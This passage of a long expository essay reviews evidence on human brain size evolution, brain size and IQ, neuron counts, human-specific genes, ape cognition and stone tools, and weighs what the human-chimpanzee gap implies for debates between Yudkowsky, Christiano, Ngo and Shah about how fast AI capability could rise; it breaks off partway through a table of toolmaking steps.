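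DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives a single skull from one century as much weight as hundreds from another. They replaced a large and poorly documented American collection, added 15 skulls from the period with few skulls, and compared averages directly. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago averaged 1,458 cm³, and recent ones averaged 1,304 cm³.

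The size of the fall depends on the modern average. Villmoare and Grabowski thought about 1,304 cm³ was too low, and cited published estimates of 1,340 to 1,460 cm³. If the top estimate is right, brains have not shrunk. But when DeSilva's team checked the cited sources, they found averages of 1,308 to 1,392 cm³, which imply a fall of 66 to 150 cm³.

Brains have therefore probably shrunk by some amount. A search for a bend in a sparse series of averages can easily miss a real decline, and DeSilva's team cite a separate survey of some 14,000 skulls that found a loss of 100 to 150 cm³. It is much less certain when the decline began. The team showed that skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago differ in volume, but they would also differ if the decline had begun 8,000 years ago. The anthropologist John Hawks, quoted in Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*,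 also warns that skull collections contain too many men of European ancestry to establish a global trend.

Both sides agree that *Homo sapiens* brains showed no upward trend before the end of the Ice Age. Brain size in Gingerich's series rose until about 10,000 years ago, but the series pooled *Homo sapiens* with other hominins, so the rise may not have happened within *Homo sapiens*. *Homo sapiens* brains therefore stopped growing long before farming began, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that they shrank.

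### Why they might have shrunk

Bodies shrank too. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports measurements of 383 people who lived in the central Mediterranean over the last 30,000 years. Their height and weight fell to a minimum about 6,500 years ago and then gradually recovered. Smaller bodies explain only part of the decrease in brain size. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that people lost about 5 kg, which would account for 22 cm³ of the decrease.

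Climate may have contributed. *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans* (2022) compared 298 specimens from the last 50,000 years with climate records and found smaller brains in warmer periods. One proposed reason is that leaner bodies and smaller organs lose heat more easily. But the largest warming in that period came at the end of the Ice Age, shortly before farming and larger settlements, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs.

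Hawks told Live Science that brains have grown again over the last 150 years in industrialising countries, probably in large part because people eat better. That is only about six generations, which is very little time for genetic change. If better food can enlarge brains so quickly, poor food in early farming communities could have shrunk them without any selection for smaller brains. We therefore can't assume that the decline was evolution reversing the earlier growth.

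### The cost in food

The brain uses about 20 per cent of an adult's resting energy and a much larger share of a child's. Mahon puts the share at 50 to 55 per cent at birth and over 65 per cent at the age of four or five. If energy use rises in proportion to volume, a brain 10 per cent larger would raise an adult's resting energy needs by 2 per cent and a five-year-old's by 6.5 per cent. The percentage increase is greatest when children depend on others to feed them.

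Comparisons between species also suggest that food matters. *Shrunken Social Brains?* cites research in which diet predicted primate brain size better than any other factor, including social group size. Brains much larger than ours are possible in animals that can eat enough to support them. Human brains weigh about 1.4 kg, while elephant brains weigh up to 6 kg and sperm whale brains up to 9.2 kg.

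The energy explanation is strong because researchers can measure how much energy the brain uses in living people. But it cannot explain by itself why brains stopped growing, because hominins had already met the energy needs of one increase after another. For growth to stop, the next increase had to bring too little benefit to make up for the extra energy it required.

### Birth and childhood

The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that walking upright favoured a narrow pelvis while larger brains needed a wider one, a conflict biologists call the obstetrical dilemma. He suggested that human mothers coped by giving birth relatively early in a baby's development. A newborn human's brain is about 400 cm³, 28 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for newborn chimpanzees and about 70 per cent for newborn macaques.

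Neanderthals seem to have faced similar difficulties. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports that Neanderthal women, like women today, had more room in the pelvis than men at all three levels anatomists measure. The likely reason is that both had to give birth to babies with large heads.

A recent paper, *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, challenges the idea that humans have an unusual problem. It compared newborn heads with the entrance to the birth canal across the primate order and found that humans have a tight fit, but some smaller primates have a tighter one. This undermines a familiar diagram in which humans stand apart from other primates. The trade-off remains, and the paper concludes that many primates have obstetrical dilemmas of their own. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) defend the existence of the human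 one in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*.

Data from living people support a trade-off too. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* describes a large study using UK Biobank, a British health database. People with wider birth canals walked more slowly and had a higher risk of hip arthritis. People with narrower canals had more obstructed labours and emergency caesareans but fewer pelvic floor disorders. Genes accounted for 25 to 40 per cent of the variation in the canal's dimensions, so selection could have widened the canal if larger heads had been valuable enough.

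The birth canal also limits only the size of the newborn's head, and nearly three quarters of human brain growth happens after birth. The adult brain could be 10 per cent larger with no change in the newborn's brain if brain size at birth fell only from 28 to about 25 per cent of adult size. The pelvis is therefore a weak explanation for why adult brains stopped getting larger, unless babies could not safely be born any less developed.

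When more of the brain's growth happens after birth, children need food and protection for longer. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* links the long development of the human brain to early birth. But the brain reaches half its adult volume by the end of the first year and all of it by five or six, many years before a child is grown, so most of a long childhood must serve some other purpose, such as learning. Slow maturation probably limited brain size mainly by making the demanding early years harder to extend.

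### How much a larger brain adds to test scores

Brain scans of living people offer a rough check on whether extra tissue still adds ability. Yudkowsky used a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and intelligence, close to the 0.33 found in a 2005 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies). Later estimates are mostly lower. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues pooled 86 studies and got 0.24. They also repeated the calculation many times, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. Most reasonable choices gave results in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37.

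The early figures, such as the correlation of 0.51 reported by the first study to use magnetic resonance imaging, were too high partly because small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Large studies avoid much of this problem. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) cites one that found a correlation of 0.275, and *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* cites another, by Nave and colleagues, that found 0.19.

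| Estimate | People | Correlation | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 meta-analysis | 1,530 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Study cited by Moodie and colleagues | 18,363 | 0.275 | 8% |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% |

The studies used different tests, which may explain some of the spread. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) still summarised the correlation as about 0.3 in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*.

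IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If brain size and IQ have a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (about 10 per cent) larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points higher (0.24 × 15). With a correlation of 0.33, they would be expected to score about 5 points higher. Either difference is modest, and brain size is a poor guide to any individual's score.

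A correlation between brain size and test scores could also arise because good childhood nutrition improves both. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* used gene variants to test for cause and effect. Children inherit a random selection of their parents' variants, so variants that enlarge the brain work somewhat like a natural experiment. People with more of these variants tended to have higher cognitive ability, which suggests that larger brains help. However, the estimated effect varied more between variants than chance would explain, and some variants may affect ability in other ways.

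### Whether extra intelligence stopped paying

DeSilva and colleagues suggest that larger and more specialised societies reduced the need for individual brainpower, because people could rely on what others knew and, later, on writing. Someone with a slightly smaller brain would then save energy and lose little. The fitness return on a larger brain could therefore fall even if the extra size improved thinking as much as ever.

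Apart from the disputed date, their main support is a comparison with ants, which also live in large societies and divide up their work. But the team notes in its later reply that selection has enlarged workers' brains in some highly social ant species and reduced them in others, so the comparison does not predict whether human brains should have grown or shrunk. Ants also differ from people in that most workers leave reproduction to the queen, whereas people with specialised jobs have their own children and compete with one another.

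This explanation also cannot account for the original halt, since human brains had stopped growing long before cities or writing. Shared knowledge in small groups of hunter-gatherers might have had a similar effect earlier, but nobody has measured how many more children a slightly cleverer person had 200,000 years ago. Models do not yet make up for this missing evidence. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model that reproduces the growth over 2.8 million years fairly well and then produces a fall of about 20 g. This fall begins around 180,000 years ago, much earlier than in the fossils, and is smaller than the fossils suggest.

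### A limit on bodies or on minds

The evidence suggests that brains stopped growing because a larger brain no longer improved survival and reproduction enough to offset the demands of maintaining and raising a large-brained body. The energy demands are well measured, and birth and childhood add to them. The evidence that the benefit was too small is mostly the fact that brains stopped growing.

Falling cognitive returns may still have played a part. A gain of about 4 IQ points for a 10 per cent larger brain is small, so the brain's high demand for food could more easily cancel it out. Researchers would need the same figure for *Homo erectus* to know whether the gain shrank as brains grew, which they cannot get from fossils. The scans are evidence against the stronger claim that extra tissue had stopped helping altogether by the time brains reached their present size.

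Even if brain volume had reached a firm limit, ability could still have increased. Brain size and test scores have a correlation of 0.24, so differences in brain size leave 94 per cent of the variation in scores unexplained. The brain also continued to change after it stopped growing. Early *Homo sapiens* had longer, lower braincases than people do today, and according to Mahon the modern rounded shape emerged only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the new shape improved thinking, but selection could still alter the brain without making it bigger.

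## What separates humans from chimpanzees

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. Chimpanzee brains are also about as large as those of early hominins such as *Australopithecus*, so researchers often use chimpanzees as a stand-in for the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans. They are an imperfect stand-in because they have been evolving for as long as humans have since the two lineages split.

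The comparison between humans and chimpanzees matters in arguments about AI because a modest biological difference seems to have led to an enormous difference in power. The biological difference looks larger or smaller depending on whether one compares neurons, genes or behaviour.

### Neurons

For years, most neuroscientists put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, a figure that Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could not trace to any study. In 2009, a group led by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated the number at 86 billion instead. The group turned brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted small samples, and scaled up the counts to estimate the total. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and most of the rest are in the cerebellum at the back.

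Herculano-Houzel gave the cortex figures below in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas or orangutans, and the total for those apes is calculated from that ratio. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives the macaque count. The chimpanzee total is a rough estimate that assumes chimpanzees have as many neurons per cubic centimetre as humans.

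| Species | Whole brain (billions) | Cerebral cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86 | 16 |
| Gorillas and orangutans | about 29 | 9 |
| Chimpanzees | about 26 | 6 to 7 |
| Macaques | 6.4 | |

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass, and humans fit the same line as monkeys. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons elsewhere in the brain also fits the primate pattern. Humans have more neurons than any other primate, including about two and a half times as many in the cortex as a chimpanzee, but on this view they do not have a special kind of brain.

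The count of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of only four men. From these, Goriely calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the true average. The four counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, so the standard error was 8.1/√4, or about 4 billion, and for a sample of four the interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the average. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion.

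The women's brains were lighter, which might explain much of the gap. But among the women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest weighed 1,014 g and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 g and had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to overturn a pattern that holds from macaques to humans, but they suggest that the pattern predicts an individual's neuron count poorly. Even 61 billion neurons would be more than twice the estimated chimpanzee total.

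Counts of neurons in the cortex vary more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Individual people in these studies ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. If the lowest count is right, some people have barely more cortical neurons than an average chimpanzee. The studies used different methods, which weakens the comparison, but it is still a reason to doubt that neuron count alone separates the two species.

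Researchers also dispute whether all parts of the brain scaled up equally, mostly in relation to the prefrontal region, which is important for planning and abstract thought. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that this region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) report that prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. These findings differ partly because the first is a share of neurons and the second a share of tissue, and partly because anatomists draw the boundary of the region in different places.

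No one has found a major part of the human brain that other primates lack. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* notes that even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which people need for language, exist in other primates and seem to help them communicate. But cell counts and maps of brain regions show little about how neurons connect, so two brains with similar parts could work quite differently.

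### Genes

Neurons come from progenitor cells, and the number of neurons depends heavily on when these cells stop copying themselves. Early in development, most progenitors divide into two more progenitors, so their number doubles with each round. Later they begin to produce neurons. Each extra round of doubling therefore doubles the final number of neurons, and producing 2.5 times as many neurons would take only about 1.3 extra rounds (log₂ 2.5) if nothing else changed.

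Small differences in timing can have large effects. Human pregnancies last only about three weeks longer than those of chimpanzees. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* also cites experiments on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. One stage in the division of progenitor cells took 17.5 hours in human organoids and 12.8 in those of chimpanzees. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size of the human brain mainly to fast fetal growth that continues into early infancy, which it traces to changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes.

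Geneticists have since identified several stretches of DNA that affect progenitors and work only in humans and their extinct relatives. One is the gene ARHGAP11B, which began as an incomplete copy of an older gene about five million years ago. A later change to a single letter of its DNA gave its protein a new ending. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification* (Florio, Albert and colleagues, 2015) reports that mouse embryos made to produce this protein developed more basal progenitors, a type that can divide repeatedly before producing neurons. In some embryos, the normally smooth cortex folded. In 2022 another team added the gene to chimpanzee organoids and also got more basal progenitors. When the team blocked the gene's effect in human organoids, the number of basal progenitors fell to about the chimpanzee level.

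The NOTCH2NL genes are partial copies of NOTCH2, a gene that helps stop progenitors from turning into neurons too early. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions. *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis* (Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the human versions began to work three to four million years ago. Organoids without them produced neurons sooner and ended up smaller. People missing the stretch of chromosome that contains these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones, although the stretch also contains other genes.

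Work published in 2025 suggests that such changes acted in combination. Eşiyok and colleagues found in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB* that a NOTCH2NL gene increases the supply of progenitors, while its neighbour NBPF14 pushes them towards becoming the basal type. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu and colleagues studied HARE5, a piece of DNA that controls how active a nearby gene is. Mice given the human version grew brains about 6.5 per cent larger. Four single-letter differences from the chimpanzee version accounted for the human version's stronger effect on progenitors.

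None of these changes could have turned an ape's brain into a human one by itself. The NOTCH2NL genes were probably working before three million years ago, when hominin brains were still little larger than a chimpanzee's. Many other changes must have contributed, because brains then took about three million years to triple in size, with long plateaus. The genetic evidence shows that small edits can add neurons, but there is much less evidence that they add intelligence. In one experiment, adult mice with ARHGAP11B did better on a test of flexible memory, an ability far simpler than human abstract reasoning.

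### Behaviour

Apes can do many things that people once thought only humans could do. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), they make tools, cooperate to solve problems, learn simple sign language and teach one another enough to keep simple traditions going. The chapter describes a test in which an animal points to one of two amounts of food and receives the other, so it gets more by pointing to the smaller amount. Chimpanzees who had learned number symbols chose correctly when symbols stood for the amounts, but failed when they could see real food. Children first pass this test at age three to three and a half. The chapter endorses a rule of thumb that apes can normally reach the level of a child of three and a half, but no further.

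*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known direct comparison. It compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half on the same physical and social tests. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding cause and effect. The social tests involved copying a solution, communicating and working out what someone else wanted or could see.

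On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans got 59 per cent. On the social tests, children got 74 per cent, roughly twice the score of either ape species. The gap was widest for copying, where most children passed all the tests and most apes passed none. In one copying task, an experimenter showed how to pop open a plastic tube to reach the food inside. Children tended to copy the method, while apes tried to break the tube or pull the food out with their teeth.

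Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the idea that humans evolved a special ability to learn from others and that most of their other advantages come from it. If so, a fairly narrow change could have led to very broad abilities.

Several primatologists, including Frans de Waal and Christophe Boesch, objected in a 2008 letter to *Science* that the children and the apes had not taken the same test. The experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children also had a parent with them. These differences matter most for tests of copying, but they can't easily explain the whole gap, since the same apes did well on physical tests with the same experimenters.

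Upbringing is harder to rule out as an explanation. *The Evolution of Intelligence* stresses that an individual ape's abilities depend heavily on how it grew up and what it had a chance to learn. By the age of two and a half, a child has spent thousands of hours with adults who point, talk and demonstrate. Most of the apes lived in sanctuaries and had no comparable training. Apes raised by humans get the same kind of help as children, though some researchers dismiss those apes' achievements as artificial. A fair test would need children and apes with the same upbringing, which no experimenter could arrange on a significant scale.

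The children's age also affects the result. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared children aged two to four with young chimpanzees and bonobos. The two-year-olds matched the apes on physical tasks, but the four-year-olds were ahead on these as well, while the apes had hardly improved. The original result therefore does not show that humans and chimpanzees have equal general intelligence apart from culture. The four-year-olds' lead might come from two more years of learning from adults or from a larger brain that was still maturing, and these tests can't separate the two.

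### From a small change to a great deal of power

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated online what the comparison between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump because, in his view, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. He added that natural selection adds genes a few at a time, so the many abilities that separate people from chimpanzees cannot each have needed a large set of new genes. He concluded that some small addition to a brain like a chimpanzee's must have improved many abilities at once.

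If AI is similar, a small improvement near human level might turn a system of little use into one that transforms the world. Making the system larger could be enough. Hominin brains took millions of years to triple in size, but an AI developer with enough money can build a system three times larger in one go.

The evidence on neurons and genes supports part of this, because the human brain seems to contain little that is entirely new. But the 95 per cent figure is an impression, since nobody knows how to measure the share of a brain's design that matters. The step from apes to humans also looks more abrupt than it was because the species in between are extinct. *Homo sapiens* lived for around 290,000 years without farming, so a human brain was not enough by itself to produce industrial power.

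### Christiano's objection

In AI debates, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far more powerful. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for what he called a slow takeoff, though it would strike most people as very fast. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His general reason was that developers usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already have huge effects.

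Humans and chimpanzees look like a counterexample, and Christiano considered them the best argument on the other side. His answer has several steps:

1. Natural selection favours only what helps now, and technology, science and shared knowledge do very little to help a chimpanzee leave more offspring.
2. A few simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at these things. Selection would have had little reason to spread the changes.
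3. The value of a skill can shift as a species and its surroundings change. A skill that once made no difference to survival can come under strong selection quite suddenly.
4. Even then, selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge to the next generation. Whole groups gain far more.
5. The traits under selection change gradually, but other traits can change very fast. Selection never favoured human control of the planet as such, so a jump in that control is no surprise.
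6. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. Usefulness should therefore improve fairly smoothly, even if less important features jump.

An AI system with as much raw ability as a chimpanzee would therefore not resemble a chimpanzee in practice, because its developers would have directed that ability towards work people want done. Christiano concluded that the human case provides little evidence about whether intelligence itself tends to improve in jumps.

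Herrmann and colleagues found that the largest difference between young children and chimpanzees was in learning from others. This fits the account reasonably well, because under step 3 selection for that ability probably began late. The fourth step is less certain. People can spread their own genes by teaching their children or helping relatives, but nobody has measured how much reproductive advantage a slightly better teacher or pupil had in an early hominin group.

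### Could other animals have had culture?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this the changing selection pressures argument and examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Ngo identified two claims that must both be true for Christiano's argument to hold. The first is that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Ngo gave the first a 50 per cent chance of being true and the second 30 per cent.

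If the two answers were independent, the chance that both are yes would be 15 per cent. A reader made a similar calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that an argument several levels down in a debate leaves out most of what matters, so even a clear result there should not change the overall view much.

The first question turns on why other animals have so little culture. Ngo considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

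| Explanation | Chance | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until other mental and social skills are nearly human | 40% | A jump is more likely |
| Culture would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Christiano may be right |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve until other skills are nearly human | 15% | A jump is more likely |

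Ngo supported the first explanation by noting that chains of learning lengthen as copying gets more accurate, so a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. To support the second, Ngo noted that language needs both a speaker and a listener, and that listeners may be deceived or may never return the favour. But many animals help one another despite similar problems, often starting with relatives. If early forms of culture were even more useful than that kind of help, it is odd that they did not spread in the same way.

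Ngo later defined a simple change as one that moderate selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, a short time compared with the seven million years since humans split from chimpanzees. The time limit helps because almost any evolutionary change would count as simple given enough time.

### Will developers miss something simple?

Ngo gave a lower figure for the second question. AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), a critical book about an early type. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

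The longer a useful idea goes unnoticed, the larger the jump it could cause when someone finds it. Suppose a new method's advantage over existing ones grows with the computing power available. Finding it early would bring a small improvement, but finding it after ten years of growth in computing power would bring a large one. Ngo thought AI was probably moving into this situation. If more computing power can instead make up for a missing idea, steady growth in computing power would make progress smoother.

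Developers may also fail to select for what they want. They train neural networks on tasks they can measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other tasks. Important abilities could then appear as side effects, much as the ability to do science did in humans. Ngo conceded that people can work around an AI system's weaknesses. An animal with only half the skills it needs to survive will die, but a program that does half of a job well is still valuable if a person does the other half.

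The history of technology favours Christiano here. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, and describes large jumps as extremely rare across all technologies. AI Impacts found no argument strong enough to justify expecting one in AI. Ngo replied that most technologies are a poor comparison because engineers design them in detail, whereas training produces most of a neural network's inner workings.

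### Shah's answer

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, thought Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. Shah thought the important difference was that selection had not favoured early forms of culture, whereas developers would favour useful AI. He considered it obvious that simple changes could make an ape better at culture, because humans evolved from apes, and irrelevant whether evolution was a clever or a stupid process.

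Shah gave the example of a physicist who, after years of studying physics, takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually quickly. The physicist's ability in algebra appears to jump, even though their ability in physics has grown steadily. It would be strange to call the late start in algebra an oversight, since the physicist wasn't trying to learn it before. By similar reasoning, Shah expected useful AI to progress smoothly even if people were no better than evolution at finding improvements, as long as they kept choosing systems for their usefulness.

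This weakens Ngo's point about *Perceptrons*, because researchers who overlook a good idea may still be selecting for usefulness. It does not fully answer the point about side effects. A developer may choose the system that scores best on short programming tasks, but that score may be a poor guide to how well the system would run a research project. When developers select for a measurable substitute, the ability people care about can still improve in jumps.

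Ngo and Shah also discussed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, each time choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah expected much steadier progress than in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump. The thought experiment isolates their disagreement well because it keeps the kind of brain the same and changes only what is selected for.

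### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky conceded that selecting for general ability should change the curve somewhat. But he thought chimpanzees are of so little use because they lack generality, and that Christiano had misunderstood this. Building a nuclear power plant takes skill in physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal could evolve a separate ability for each. Humans evolved to chip stone and outwit one another, and the same brains turned out to be capable of all these skills.

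He argued that, whatever selection favoured, this shows that some possible designs for minds gain a lot of capability from a small change: "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." Pursuing a different target can change when a developer reaches such a design, but the design still exists.

Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then finding reasons to set aside the exceptions. The slow scenario requires AI general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to lead to something far more powerful in that time, and Yudkowsky asked what such a system would be like. He gave examples where most of the ingredients had brought few of the rewards. He wrote, for instance, that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

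Christiano replied that AI would gradually become more useful in each field until its output was comparable with people's. He expected it to overtake human researchers at about the time it was improving AI as fast as they were, and its effect would then take about a year to double, not weeks. He thought culture must likewise have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history this had happened, which the fossils and tools do not show.

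### What each side would have to show

Christiano's objection weakens the argument from chimpanzees if a change in what selection favoured could plausibly have caused the jump, and the behavioural evidence makes that plausible. To justify predicting smooth AI progress, he would also have to show that partly general systems are valuable and that developers can measure the kinds of usefulness that matter most. Coding tools offer some support. In 2021 he predicted a series of poor coding assistants that would slowly get better. Unlike chimpanzees, which have almost no economic value, coding tools did become widely useful before any system could do everything a person can.

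A fairly small number of genetic changes led from apes to humans, which shows that an ape's brain was not far from a general mind. But the change took millions of years and passed through several species whose abilities nobody can test, so it is not enough to establish Yudkowsky's argument. He would also have to show that general ability rises steeply near the human level even when selection favours it throughout, and that AI systems will reach such a steep rise before less general systems have changed the economy. Evidence that extinct hominins improved quickly at many unrelated skills together could support the first claim. Comparing human and chimpanzee brains cannot establish the second, because it is about AI.

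## Three million years of stone tools

Christiano supposed that culture overtook genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast, and Yudkowsky asked when that was. Stone tools are the best evidence on this question, because they are the only record of what hominins could do that covers the whole period of brain growth. They were all made in the same basic way, by striking a lump of stone, called a core, to break off a sharp piece, called a flake. Archaeologists can therefore compare tools made a million years apart, and they can often tell from the scars on a core how its maker worked.

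### From Lomekwi to prepared cores

The oldest known tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers struck flakes more than 10 cm long from a stone, either by resting it on an anvil and hitting it with another stone or by swinging it against the anvil. *Australopithecus afarensis*, whose brain was little larger than a chimpanzee's, may have made them, so toolmaking probably began before brains had grown much. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) uses the ages of known sites to estimate that hominins first flaked stone on purpose about 3.9 million years ago. Only one of those sites is older than 2.9 million years, so the estimate is rough.

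The Oldowan tradition appeared about 2.9 million years ago and was the main way of making tools for roughly 1.1 million years. An Oldowan maker held the core in one hand, struck it near the edge with a hammerstone in the other to break off flakes, and turned it to find the next good place to strike. Cut marks on animal bones show that hominins butchered carcasses with the flakes.

Acheulean tools, of which the hand-axe is the best known, first appeared about 1.76 million years ago. To make a hand-axe, the maker struck off a large flake or chose a suitable cobble, then removed smaller flakes from both faces until the piece was long and sharp-edged. Removing a flake from one face often creates the surface the maker must strike to work the other, so a careless blow can spoil later ones. Hominins made Acheulean tools for about 1.3 million years, until around 500,000 years ago, and later in some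 places.

To make a prepared core, a toolmaker shapes the stone so that a later blow will detach a flake of a planned form. Toolmakers in South Africa were producing large flakes this way by about 900,000 years ago. In the best-known version, Levallois, the maker trims the core until one face is gently domed, chips the spot where the final blow will land, and then strikes. Most of the effort goes into stone that the maker will throw away. According to Key, Levallois-like methods date to 400,000 years ago, and Levallois flaking proper in South Africa and Kenya dates to between 320,000 and 280,000 years ago. Neanderthals were still using Levallois flaking not long before they died out.

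### Why the hand-axe changed so little

At 25 years per generation, the Acheulean lasted about 52,000 generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene variant with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population, so dozens of such variants could have spread one after another while the hand-axe kept its basic form. Culture may have overtaken genetic evolution in other areas by then, but it had not in stoneworking.

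Some of the apparent lack of change comes from how archaeologists label the tools. In the doctoral thesis *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) points out that they have no consistent rule for where a tradition such as the Acheulean begins and ends, so the name covers a good deal of variation. Toolmakers added large cleavers and early prepared cores during the period, and by 500,000 years ago toolmakers at Boxgrove in England were thinning their hand-axes and resharpening them with a blow across the edge. Even so, these are few changes for such a long period.

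One explanation is that hominins copied one another accurately and rarely tried anything new. Key suggests that effective social learning kept both Oldowan and Acheulean methods stable. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins lost the skill and had to reinvent it.

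The opposite explanation is that hominins hardly needed to copy, because anyone who broke enough stones would rediscover the same shapes. Paige describes an experiment by Moore and Perston in which a skilled stoneworker with no tool in mind repeatedly chose where to strike at random from the places that would yield a flake. Some of the results looked like hand-axes and others like simple prepared cores. However, the stoneworker already knew how to strike well. In another study Paige cites, people with nobody to learn from found it difficult to make even simple flakes, and people did better the more teaching they received. The finished tools look much the same under either explanation, so their similarity is poor evidence of how accurately hominins copied.

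Makers may also have reached the limit of what they could learn. *Homo erectus* grew up faster than people do today and had less time to practise. Key notes that preparing a core's striking surface, which makers began to do about 500,000 years ago, takes more hand force than earlier ways of handling cores. Few hand bones survive to show when hominins could manage it. Or hominins may have had little reason to change their tools. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* argues that they adapted to new conditions by using old tools for new purposes. Nobody has found a way to measure how much each of these factors mattered, but the plateau in brain size that Gingerich found, from 1.5 million to about 700,000 years ago, falls within the same period.

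### Counting the steps

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of cumulative culture without relying on names for tool traditions, such as "Acheulean". They broke toolmaking into 33 possible steps, called procedural units. Examples include using a hard hammer, turning the core, trimming the striking surface, heating the stone to make it flake better, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them off. They then read published descriptions of tools and recorded which steps the makers had used, following a written codebook so that others could repeat the work. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*, they compared 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

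They also needed to know how complex a technology can get without cumulative culture, so they used three baselines: tools that other primates make and use, tools that inexperienced people made in experiments, and the products of random flaking. These took one to six steps. The table gives some of the counts from Paige's thesis.

| Technology | Age | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees cracking nuts with a hammer and anvil | today | 2 |
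| Chimpanzees making brush-tipped probes to fish for termites | today | 6 |
| Prepared core from random flaking | experiment | 5 |
| Lomekwi, Kenya | 3.3 million years | 2 |
| Gona, Ethiopia (Oldowan) | 2.6 million | 3 |
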